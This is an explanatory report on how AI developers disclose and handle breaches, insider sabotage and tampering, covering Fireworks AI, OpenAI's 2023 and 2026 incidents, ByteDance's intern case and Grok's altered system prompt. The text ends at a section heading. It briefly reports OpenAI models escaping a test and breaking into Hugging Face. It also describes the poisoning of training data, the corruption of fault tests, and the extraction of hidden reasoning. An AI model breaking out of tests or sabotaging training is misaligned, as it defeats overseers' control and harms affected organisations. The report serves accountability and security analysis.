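# How AI developers disclose and handle attacks, threats and sabotage

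## What can be attacked, and whom a developer can tell

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train large AI models. Criminals break into their systems, foreign governments want their research, employees sometimes steal from them or damage their work, and some people have threatened their staff. After such an event, the developer usually knows more than anyone else about what happened and largely decides who else finds out. The law requires disclosure only in some cases. After an incident in July 2026, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that lawmakers should narrow this gap.

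Notification means telling a particular party, such as a regulator, the police or a customer. Public disclosure means publishing that the incident happened, with or without details. A company can notify many parties without disclosing anything publicly.

### Four kinds of event

An intrusion from outside is an ordinary hack, in which someone gets into a company's systems without permission, often with a stolen password or access key. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, suffered two in October 2026. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that in the first, someone used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that in the second, attackers got into an outside cloud provider and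 from there reached Fireworks' development machines.

Outsiders often get user data from such a break-in. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers read AI chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of the workspaces at Notion, a productivity software company that used Fireworks. The ride-hailing company Uber had to warn almost 150,000 drivers that their names, addresses and licence numbers had been stolen, according to the Russian business site Инк. Greig describes another kind of attack, "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to large language models and resell it. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day.

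An insider is an employee, intern or contractor who misuses access that the company gave them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that insiders may be working with foreign governments or criminal organisations, and that a developer's internal models, which are often more capable than any it sells, are valuable targets. Insiders can also take research secrets, meaning the methods and unpublished results from which a rival could learn how to build a comparable model. A departing engineer can remember some of these, but taking the rest requires exfiltration, which means copying data out of an organisation's systems without permission.

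Sabotage is deliberate damage to a developer's work, such as corrupting a training run. Tampering is an unauthorised change to a model, its training data, its code or its system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before any user's message). Both put the model's integrity at risk, meaning the assurance that it behaves as its developer built it to. Outsiders and staff can do either. Delaney and colleagues describe how someone might poison the next model's training data or corrupt the tests meant to catch faults.

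Threats and violence against people belong on the list because they can arise from the same disputes over AI, even when no data is taken. They endanger staff, and the police are needed sooner than the security team. Publicizing them can alert colleagues and people at other companies, but it can also reveal where someone lives or prompt someone else to do the same.

A real incident can involve several of these kinds of attack. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, was one of the customers affected by the Fireworks breaches. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that an attacker took an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, used it to copy data containing further credentials, and eventually planted a doctored version of an Anthropic add-on in Cursor's marketplace. The intrusion at Fireworks thus led to theft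 and then tampering at Cursor, against users who may never have heard of Fireworks. In such cases, how soon the first company discloses its breach can matter a lot to the second.

### Why a stolen or altered model is a special problem

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. While the weights stay on the developer's computers, the developer can watch for misuse and ban accounts. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that safeguards "can be bypassed" once a model runs on somebody else's hardware. He was talking about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, but the point applies equally to a stolen copy.

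A company can change a stolen password, but it has no similar remedy for stolen model weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, stress that nobody can recall weights after release. They expect stolen weights to pose similar risks, possibly with none of the mitigations. The thief could strip the safeguards from a model more capable than any available for download, and would have no reputation or licence to protect. Companies cannot get stolen medical records back either, but a stolen model can also keep doing new work, such as writing code, for as long as the thief has computers to run it.

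Tampering raises a different problem, because engineers cannot read a model's weights as they would read ordinary program code. A model with a planted fault may behave normally in every test they run. Delaney and colleagues warn that sabotage of AI research may be hard to detect and may compound, since developers use current models to help produce the data and tests for later ones. A developer may therefore know that an intruder reached its training system but not whether the model is sound. This is awkward to announce, but a hospital or bank using the model would want to know it.

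At least 700 million people rely on the leading AI systems each week, according to Bengio and colleagues. Makers of phones and operating systems have customers on that scale too, so the number of users sets AI developers apart only in degree, if at all.

### The public record on weight theft

Bengio and colleagues write that, as of December 2025, "there are no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft". But they mention other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

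The sentence is carefully worded and offers limited reassurance. It covers theft but not leakage, which the same passage names as a separate way for closed weights to get out. It also covers only publicly confirmed cases, so the record would look the same if a victim never noticed a theft, or noticed and kept quiet. A clean record would be more reassuring if companies had to report thefts. The passage adds that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and that some developers have made no public security commitments.

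Later events have tested this finding, but distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, does not overturn it. OpenAI said that it had stopped a large distillation campaign in July 2026 and linked the main cluster of activity to people connected with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. According to Хакер's *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026), OpenAI's systems logged more than 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users over two days. By OpenAI's account, these users got the models to reveal reasoning that the company meant to keep hidden, without breaking encryption or entering a database. Such text can help a rival train an imitation, but it does not give the rival the model's weights.

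The Fireworks breaches are harder to dismiss. Claims Journal, reprinting a Bloomberg story, quotes the company as saying that the first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, and Инк report that the affected data included model weights. If the attackers copied those weights, the December 2025 finding is out of date as written.

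The Fireworks case may not change much. "Affected" weights were not necessarily copied, and an incomplete model may not run. Fireworks deals largely in open-weight models, so the weights were quite possibly customers' own adaptations of models that anyone can download. Losing those could hurt a customer badly, but it would not give a stranger a leading closed model, which is the danger Bengio and colleagues have in mind. None of these reports lists such a model among the losses, so the narrower claim, that nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights, still holds.

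### Whom to tell, when, and how much

A company can disclose an incident to some audiences and not others, and each audience can do something different with the information.

| Audience | What it can do once it knows | What telling it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Order a review, replace managers, pay for repairs | A suspect may be among the executives who brief it |
| Staff | Change passwords, offer evidence, watch for a repeat | An insider learns that the company is looking |
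| Police and intelligence services | Investigate, make arrests, compare the attack with secret knowledge of foreign groups | The company loses some control over timing |
| Regulators | Check the company's account, spot patterns across companies | The company may face penalties |
| Peer companies | Look for the same attacker, close the same hole | Rivals learn about the company's systems |
| Affected parties | Cancel keys, watch for fraud, inspect their own systems | A mistaken warning causes needless work and alarm |
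| The public | Judge the company, choose another product, press for rules | Attackers and imitators read it too |

An affected party is a person or organisation whose data, systems or safety an incident puts at risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, triggering ‘unprecedented’ breach*, Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, calls for laboratories to develop the ability to tell affected parties, ideally before any harm. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, calls for mandatory disclosure of security incidents in the same story.

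Intelligence services and peer companies probably matter more to AI developers than to most victims of hacking. States are among the likely attackers, and Bengio and colleagues point out that developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, argue that no single company can meet such threats alone. They asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere what would most improve AI security, and the sharing of threat information and incident reports came second in importance, behind a national strategy of deterrence. (Some of the authors work for firms that sell AI security services, though incident sharing is not among the recommendations they list as good for those businesses.)

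Fireworks told Notion about unauthorised access on the evening of 2 November 2026, and the first assessment was that only synthetic test data had been exposed. UA.NEWS's *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that Notion cut the connection and deleted its files the next morning, that Fireworks warned on 6 November that real customer records might be involved, and that Notion began writing to affected customers on 9 November. The first notice was worth sending even though it was wrong about the most important fact, because Notion could cut the connection without knowing exactly what had been exposed.

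The delays are harder to defend. According to Инк, Fireworks noticed the second intrusion on 24 October, nine days before it told Notion. The stolen transcripts contained whatever users had typed, including passwords. Someone who had pasted a password into a chat had no reason to change it until the warning came.

A company separately chooses how much detail to disclose, and can revise that choice as it learns more. OpenAI (2026) published a first notice about the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, added an update on 29 July that named its outside advisers, and promised a technical report once its review was complete. Attribution, a finding about who carried out an attack and the level of confidence in that finding, often comes late or not at all. Fireworks linked its first breach to a cybercriminal group but said nothing about who was behind the second.

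Developers can also vary the level of detail by audience. Delaney and colleagues advise them to describe their defences against insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, since a published description could help the next insider get around them. They consider reporting on misbehaviour by AI models better suited to a public summary.

### Trust, accountability and security

Companies and their critics both appeal to public trust, accountability (outsiders' ability to examine what the company did and hold it responsible) and security when they argue about disclosure. Each of these aims can be a reason to disclose information or to withhold it.

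Suppose a developer finds that someone has used a contractor's password to enter the system that holds its training data. The developer does not know who the intruder is or whether they changed anything.

Telling customers about the break-in promptly helps keep their trust, because those who learn of it from a newspaper will be less likely to believe the company's next assurance. But if the company announces on Monday that its data may be corrupt and retracts this on Friday, it has alarmed people needlessly. Disclosure also helps outsiders hold the company accountable, since they cannot ask why a contractor had such access if they have never heard of the incident. However, an early statement that points to the contractor may blame someone whose only mistake was to lose a password. Disclosure can also warn other developers who may use the same contractor and be open to the same intruder, but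 the intruder may be reading the news to find out what the company has noticed.

Most of the arguments for silence in this example are arguments against telling the public immediately. They are weak reasons not to tell the police, or to keep the incident from the contractor's other clients, who can be told in confidence. Even the case against telling the public weakens once the company has fixed the vulnerability and finished its inquiry. There are lasting reasons to withhold a few facts, such as a threatened employee's home address or the workings of a control that still protects the weights, but they don't justify keeping the whole incident secret. Embarrassment also remains a motive for secrecy, and a company can easily present it as a concern for security.

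## An OpenAI breach kept private in 2023 and one published in 2026

In early 2023 a hacker took details of OpenAI's technology, and the public didn't learn of it for more than a year. In May 2026 malicious code reached two employees' computers, and about two days later the company published a notice. OpenAI concluded both times that the attacker had taken no customer data, so that finding can't explain why it published only the second breach.

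### The theft from the staff forum

In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The New York Times reported the breach on 4 July 2024, citing two anonymous people who knew of it, as SecurityWeek notes. The full text is available in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). OpenAI, which the Times was suing over copyright at the time, did not dispute the breach. Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company had "identified and fixed the underlying security issue".

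OpenAI executives told staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023, and they also informed the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. According to the Times's sources, they kept the news from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security. Fox Business gives that belief as the reason for not calling the FBI.

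### Was customer data taken?

After a breach, it is sensible to ask whether customers' details were taken. People whose passwords have leaked can change them if the company warns them, whereas a ChatGPT user in April 2023 could have done little with the news that someone had read an engineers' forum. A company can often answer the question if its logs show what the intruder opened. But employees paste all sorts of things into chats, so somebody must read everything the intruder read before concluding that it contained no customer's details.

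But asking only whether customer data was stolen leaves out the research secrets that the hacker did take, and the people who had reason to hear about the breach. Other AI developers could have used a warning about the same intruder. Business customers might have wanted to know how well OpenAI protected its internal discussions before they gave it their own documents. In *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, Jackson (2024) quotes Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, who advises companies to be careful about sharing proprietary data with AI vendors because attackers want that data too.

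Outsiders can't easily judge how much the stolen details were worth. OpenAI told Business Insider that the breach had not affected any source code repositories. The Times wrote that there was little evidence that the AI of 2024 posed a significant risk to national security. Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told the paper that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful. If the same was true of OpenAI's technology in 2023, the breach was mainly a loss of trade secrets, which companies don't normally announce. This is a fair defence of the decision not to tell the public, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.

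### How could OpenAI know who the hacker was?

OpenAI's belief about the hacker is harder to check. The company repeated it to Business Insider in July 2024, but the published reports do not explain what it was based on.

A company can learn a fair amount about a hacker without the police. The hacker might write to boast or to demand money. An amateur might connect from a home internet address or reuse a nickname from another website. A private forensics firm can compare the intruder's tools with those of known groups. OpenAI hired such a firm after each of its two 2026 incidents, though the Times story about the 2023 breach doesn't mention one.

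Such evidence can show that a particular person broke in, but it is much less useful for showing that the person was not working for anyone else, which was the question that mattered for national security. A company may find "no known ties" to a foreign government because there are none, or because it had no means of finding them. The FBI can get court orders for records from internet and payment companies, and it has classified intelligence that developers lack. OpenAI believed that no foreign government was involved, so it did not call the FBI, but without the FBI's help it had limited means of checking that belief.

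Private companies can sometimes identify an attacker. According to CPO Magazine's *Axios Supply Chain Attack Hits OpenAI*, Microsoft's threat intelligence team linked a 2026 attack on Axios, a widely used programming library, to a North Korean group. The attack also reached OpenAI, which did not name a culprit in its notice about it. Microsoft can draw on evidence from attacks against a vast number of customers, while a company investigating a single break-in to its own forum has far less evidence.

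Even a hacker who really was acting alone could have sold the material afterwards. Kolochenko says that both state-backed groups and mercenaries are targeting AI vendors. GZERO Media reports a different worry among OpenAI's employees, that if a private individual could break in, so could China. That worry was reasonable, because a lone hacker's success is, if anything, stronger evidence that a company's defences are weak than a success by a well-funded intelligence service.

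None of this shows that OpenAI was wrong about the hacker, but of the decisions its executives made in April 2023, keeping the breach from law enforcement is the hardest to justify. Breaking into a company's systems is a crime whoever does it, and the FBI also investigates private individuals. OpenAI could have reported the theft in confidence, and the FBI might have confirmed the executives' view of the hacker.

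### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its model weights or key research secrets.

In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he described what followed. He first showed the memo to some colleagues and managers, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he calls a "major security incident", he sent it to a couple of board members. By his account, the board then pressed management about security, management was unhappy with him, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning for going to the board. He says someone in the department also told him that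 worrying about Chinese espionage was racist.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that it fired him for alleged leaking, which Fortune (2024) describes as leaking to journalists. Aschenbrenner says the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing a sensitive detail. He says that when he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a human brain can) by 2027 or 2028. He also says the company told him he would have received only a warning if it had not already warned him over the security memo.

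OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that his concerns "did not lead to his separation". She added that the company disagreed with his description of its security, "notably this incident", which it had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined. Her published reply does not mention the warning from human resources. Transformer asked OpenAI about his account in June but had received no response, according to *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

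The two accounts conflict if the "major security incident" was the forum breach, because Aschenbrenner could not have written an internal memo a few weeks before the breach and also have joined the company after it. The Times took him to mean the forum breach, but he did not say in the interview which incident he meant, and a footnote to the transcript says only that an item once linked at that point was the wrong one. He may have meant a different incident, in which case OpenAI had another serious one that it did not publicise, or one side may have its dates wrong. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

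Both sides have an interest in having their version believed. Aschenbrenner was launching an investment firm, and he released a series of essays on the future of AI on the day of the interview. But he says he gave up equity worth close to $1 million rather than sign the agreement attached to it, which suggests he cared a good deal about being free to talk.

The dispute affects how much it matters that OpenAI told its staff and board about the forum breach, because they can check management only if they can act on what they learn. If Aschenbrenner is right, the board pressed for better security, but the employee who prompted it got into trouble. Helen Toner, a former director, testified in 2026 that the board was used to not being informed and had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reports. By that standard, executives were unusually open with the board about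 the breach. Staff who wanted to tell the authorities may have faced obstacles. Senator Charles Grassley asked OpenAI for records of employees' requests to disclose information to federal authorities, and asked whether it had granted them.

### The Mixpanel notice of November 2025

OpenAI used a company called Mixpanel to analyse how people used the website for its application programming interface (API), which lets programmers build OpenAI's models into their own software. According to OpenAI's notice, *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel noticed on 9 November that an attacker had copied data from its systems. It told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on 25 November it handed over the affected data. OpenAI published the notice the next day and began writing to the people concerned.

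The attacker had taken names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers, but no passwords or chats. OpenAI therefore told users they did not need new passwords and warned them to watch for convincing fake emails. It also stopped using Mixpanel. Both the 2023 test and common sense supported publishing, because customer data had been stolen and customers could use a warning.

OpenAI's original notice about the Mixpanel incident, as copied in OODA Loop's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident*, wrongly stated that users of ChatGPT "were not impacted". On 19 December OpenAI wrote that the incident had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, namely those who had sent requests to its help centre or logged in to the API website. The company called the change a clarification and described it as an addition to the text, without mentioning that the first version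 had said the opposite. The error probably did little practical harm, because OpenAI says it had notified all of these people directly in the original round of notifications.

### The TanStack breach of May 2026

TanStack is a set of open-source components for building websites, which programmers download from npm, a public library of code packages. In May 2026 an attacker exploited a faulty setting in the automated system that published TanStack's code. Runtime Verification explains that the malicious versions therefore came out under TanStack's name and looked legitimate. The malware stole credentials and used some of them to infect other packages that its victims maintained.

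OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the attack compromised two employees' devices, which the attacker used to get into a limited number of internal code repositories and copy "limited credential material". OpenAI found no evidence that the attacker had reached user data or altered the company's software.

The repositories also held OpenAI's signing certificates, which identify an app as made by OpenAI. A thief could use one to sign a fake version of ChatGPT. The notice is unclear about whether the attacker copied the certificates, but OpenAI replaced them, so everyone using OpenAI's desktop apps on macOS had to install a new version.

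It was the second such request in five weeks. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) had asked the same users to update in April, after the attack on Axios also exposed a macOS signing certificate. Backlist's *Supply-chain compromise hits 42 TanStack npm packages* (2026), which quotes TanStack's warning, gives the time the May attack began.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
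|---|---|
| 31 March | Attackers compromise Axios, and OpenAI's system for signing macOS apps runs the malicious version |
| 10 April | OpenAI publishes its Axios notice and asks macOS users to update |
| 8 May | Date set for cancelling the old certificate |
| 11 May, about 19:20 UTC | The attacker begins publishing 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages |
| 13 May | OpenAI publishes its TanStack notice and asks macOS users to update again |
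| 12 June | Date set for cancelling the replacement certificate |

OpenAI does not say when the malware reached the two devices or when the company noticed it, but it published its account only about two days after the malicious versions appeared.

OpenAI waited until 12 June to cancel the certificate because, according to the notice, cancelling it at once could have made macOS block genuine OpenAI apps when people downloaded or first opened them. In the meantime, the company had worked to block notarisation, a separate approval from Apple, for any new app signed with the old certificate. Without this approval, macOS would refuse to open a fake app unless the user overrode the warning. OpenAI promised to cancel the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse. This seems a reasonable trade-off, and it also meant that a thief would learn little of use from the notice.

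### Why OpenAI published in 2026

OpenAI could have kept the TanStack breach private under the test it applied in 2023. It found no evidence that the attacker had taken customer data, and there is no indication in the notice that a foreign government was involved. OpenAI must therefore have considered something else when it decided to publish.

The most obvious explanation for the difference is that users had to act after the later breach. Nobody outside OpenAI needed to change anything after the forum breach. After the TanStack breach, macOS users needed to update by a fixed date or their apps might stop working. *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, an undated thread on Apple's developer forum, shows how confusing that could be for someone who had missed the news. The user found OpenAI's coding app, Codex, in the bin and suspected a dispute between the two companies. An Apple support staff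 member replied with a link to the Axios notice. The Mixpanel notice also fits this explanation, since users needed to watch for fake emails.

That explains why OpenAI published something, but not why it published so much. Software companies often say very little about why people should install an update, and OpenAI could have written only that it was renewing a certificate. Instead, in both cases it gave details that users did not need in order to update their apps. After the later attack, it said that the attacker had copied credentials from its own code repositories, and it admitted that the two devices did not yet have the protections it had been introducing since the Axios attack. In the Axios case, OpenAI thought the attacker had probably failed to take the certificate, but it still published a notice and traced the problem to a mistake in its own settings.

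OpenAI may have found these incidents easier to disclose because they did not affect OpenAI alone. The Axios and TanStack attacks were already public and had many potential victims, so a notice from OpenAI was one among many. In both notices, OpenAI describes the event as part of a broader attack, and in its Mixpanel notice it stresses that the breach was not in its own systems. In 2023 OpenAI was the only known victim, so an announcement would have focused attention on its security alone, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT.

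OpenAI also had reason to change how it disclosed breaches between the two incidents. The Times story showed that an incident kept private could become public anyway, and that the delay could make the company look worse. Later that month, five senators asked OpenAI how it identified and handled cybersecurity threats, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024). According to The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* (2024), they were responding to press reports, including reports of the hack. The speed and detail of the 2026 notices are consistent with OpenAI having learned from this, though it has not said so.

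OpenAI probably published in 2026 mainly because users needed to act, though it was probably also somewhat more willing to give details once it had to speak. It is much less certain that OpenAI would now announce another theft like the one in 2023, which involved research secrets and required nothing of users, because none of the three published incidents was of that kind. There is also no sign of change in the weakest point of the 2023 decision, which was not telling law enforcement. The TanStack notice mentions a forensics firm and the companies that run the app platforms, but not the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

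In August 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, 29 members of the House of Representatives wrote to the company. They asked which internal protocols, if any, determine when it reports such incidents to affected parties, law enforcement, other AI developers and governments (Office of Representative Casar, 2026).

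## Insider tampering with models at ByteDance and xAI

The attackers in OpenAI's cases came from outside, but ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed people who already had access to their systems. Each company said an insider had interfered with its AI work without permission, though neither accused that person of spying. Outsiders had to rely largely on the companies to learn what the insiders had done and whether anyone had approved it.

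### The intern at ByteDance

Tian Keyu, a master's student at Peking University, interned for three years on ByteDance's advertising technology team. In the summer of 2024, the company concluded that he had been interfering with colleagues' training runs. It dismissed him in August and made no public announcement.

By mid-October the story had spread across Chinese social media. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, describes posts saying that a trainee had in effect planted a virus in ByteDance's training system. Some people claimed that he had attended meetings about the damage while "pretending to be clueless". Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* describes rumours that the sabotage targeted a cluster of more than 8,000 H100s, processors used to train large models, and caused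 tens of millions of dollars in losses.

ByteDance replied on 19 October with a statement on Toutiao, its own news platform. It confirmed that it had dismissed an intern, whom it did not name, for "maliciously interfering" with model training on a research project. It said that he had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models, and that the figures for processors and losses were exaggerated. It added that it had reported him to industry associations and his university.

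ByteDance's silence in August is fairly easy to defend. If its account is right, no user needed to do anything, and the accused was a student. ByteDance also told some of the people who could act on the information. His university could discipline him, and Yicai, a Chinese business news service, describes one of the associations ByteDance told as a platform on which companies such as Alibaba tackle corporate fraud. Its October statement is less satisfactory because it still disclosed very little, although people were by then publicly discussing millions of dollars in alleged damage.

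### A denial without figures

The rumours continued after ByteDance denied them. Two days after the company's statement, Fortune's headline on Rogelberg's article still presented $10 million in damages as a fact. Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model* described the rumours as claims that the intern had stolen thousands of processors and gone to jail. Both reporters had little other information, since the company had said nothing for two months and then mostly described what had not happened.

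ByteDance called the figures "seriously exaggerated" but offered none of its own, so the intern could have disrupted work on 4,000 processors or on 40. In the statement as reported, ByteDance also didn't say how long the interference lasted. Futurism quotes a commenter on the Toutiao post who claimed that the sabotage had lasted several months and wasted the team's research, but had not directly affected the product line. These claims are compatible with ByteDance's statement, but a reader in October 2024 couldn't tell whether the commenter was a colleague with first-hand knowledge or someone making things up.

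In November, ByteDance circulated an internal disciplinary notice that gave the intern's surname, dated his conduct to June and July, and attributed it to dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources. Later that month, Chinese newspapers reported that the company was suing him for 8 million yuan, then about $1.1 million. Insurance Journal's *China's ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) reports that ByteDance declined to comment on the suit and that suing an intern for such a large sum is unusual in China.

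The size of the claim is the best public evidence for ByteDance's denial. TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, reports that legal experts thought the sum was in line with the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power. A company suing for damages has good reason to claim as much as it can prove, so a claim for $1.1 million makes a loss of tens of millions look unlikely. A loss that large is still possible, because months of researchers' wasted time are hard to price and ByteDance can't have expected an intern to pay tens of millions of dollars. If the company had a similar figure in October, publishing it then would have made the denial much easier to assess.

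### The lawsuit and Tian's denials

ByteDance filed the suit in the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing. Besides the 8 million yuan, it asked for 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. An internal source told the Southern Metropolis Daily that ByteDance sued because Tian had repeatedly denied wrongdoing during its investigations, Chen reports in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*. A company insider told Yicai that Tian had also blamed another intern and complained to the police that people were defaming him.

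In December 2024, days after news of the suit broke, NeurIPS, a leading annual machine learning conference, gave a best paper award to image-generation research with Tian as first author. He had done the work with ByteDance colleagues on the same team. The award may have embarrassed ByteDance, but it was for the paper and has no bearing on whether he interfered with anyone's training runs.

Tian gave his own account in a podcast interview in October 2026. The Chinese technology publication 字母榜, in *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), compares it with ByteDance's notice and with a statement that former colleagues published in response. Tian said that another intern had been taking colleagues' share of the processors and shutting down their programs, and that the team's leader had not dealt with complaints. He said he therefore had a chatbot write a program that froze or stopped that intern's jobs. He called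 this wrong and impulsive, but also a "plain" sort of justice. He denied blaming anyone else. He said the police report concerned anonymous posts about him, and that he had cleared it with the company first.

In a statement that draws on internal records, the former colleagues allege much more extensive interference, affecting two projects over four or five months. They say he altered shared software so that the damage looked like random faults, and that he sat in on the meetings where colleagues tried to find the cause. At the worst point, by their account, teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the training runs around the clock.

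| | ByteDance, 2024 | Tian, 2026 | Former colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | June and July 2024 | About five times in roughly ten days | March to the end of July 2024 |
| Target | One team's research project | One fellow intern's programs | Two projects, one of them a large team effort |
| Motive | Dissatisfaction with the sharing of resources | Stopping a colleague who bullied others | His own project was short of processors |
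| Harm | Significant waste of resources, no effect on products | One person's experiments | Months of failed training and round-the-clock repairs |

Tian admits that he stopped programs he had no right to stop. He and his colleagues disagree about the scale and motive, and both sides have a stake in the dispute. Tian has founded a start-up that investors recently valued at $200 million. The colleagues say they lost months of work and want investors to know about it. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) confirmed that three people who signed the statement had been ByteDance interns, and that two of them were joint first authors on one of the affected projects. They were therefore in a position to know what happened, but their account may still be inaccurate.

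They are in some ways better witnesses than Tian. Several named people are risking their reputations on claims that ByteDance could contradict from its own records. They are also not just repeating their employer's account, since they date the start of the trouble earlier than ByteDance did, which is awkward for a company that had told the public the damage was exaggerated. The anonymous commenter of October 2024 now looks better informed than he or she did at the time.

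A court has ruled on the case at first instance but has not publicly resolved this dispute. It ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (roughly $75,000) for breach of contract, and rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. Bloomberg saw the ruling and reported that Tian also forfeited his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian describes the 500,000 yuan as equal to his three years' wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so the sum may already include the forfeited wages.

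The court may have made the smaller award because it thought the damage was small, because ByteDance failed to prove its losses, or because the judges thought a large claim against an intern unsuitable for other reasons. The full judgment would probably show which, but it was still unpublished as of 16 October 2026. 字母榜 points out that no court is known to have ruled on the colleagues' allegations.

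ByteDance disclosed little, and the colleagues warn in their statement that Tian's investors may not know the full story. They urge the investors to question people who worked on the projects and to look at the original records. Those records belong to ByteDance, which did not respond in October 2026 to questions about his dismissal. The two funds that backed him confirmed their investments and declined to say more.

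### Two changes to Grok's system prompt

ByteDance could keep quiet for two months because outsiders couldn't see the damage. xAI's chatbot Grok answers questions in public on the social network X, so when someone changed its system prompt, users saw the results within hours and xAI could not keep quiet.

In the first known case, in February 2025, Grok had been naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, and then briefly disregarded sources that made this claim. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had changed the prompt without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI also said the person had previously worked at OpenAI, a rival. This detail does not explain how one employee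 could alter the prompt alone.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, in replies to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's pay and another about a picture of a dog. Aric Toler, a reporter at The New York Times, documented the replies that day, and CNBC reproduced them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted a joke mocking xAI before the company had explained the replies.

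xAI published a statement on 16 May. It said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which the company said broke its internal policies and core values. Whoever made it had got around the existing review process. xAI said it had investigated thoroughly, and it made several promises:

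- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change
- to add checks so that employees could not alter a prompt without review
- to set up a team to watch for bad replies around the clock, since automated systems had missed these

xAI responded quickly, and its promises were more concrete than anything ByteDance offered. But it did not say who had made the change, why, how they had got past the review, or what had happened to them. On 15 May Grok had also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and four days later xAI had still not said whether the same change was responsible. The Decoder thought it might be, because the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream accounts in general.

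There are good reasons not to name the employee, since people online would have harassed him or her and xAI might have had the wrong person. These reasons don't apply to disclosing the person's role, whether the job included editing prompts, or whether xAI had dismissed anyone. Anonymity also removed a check on the company's account. Tian could eventually dispute ByteDance's version of events, but nobody has come forward to dispute xAI's.

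### Was the change to Grok unauthorised?

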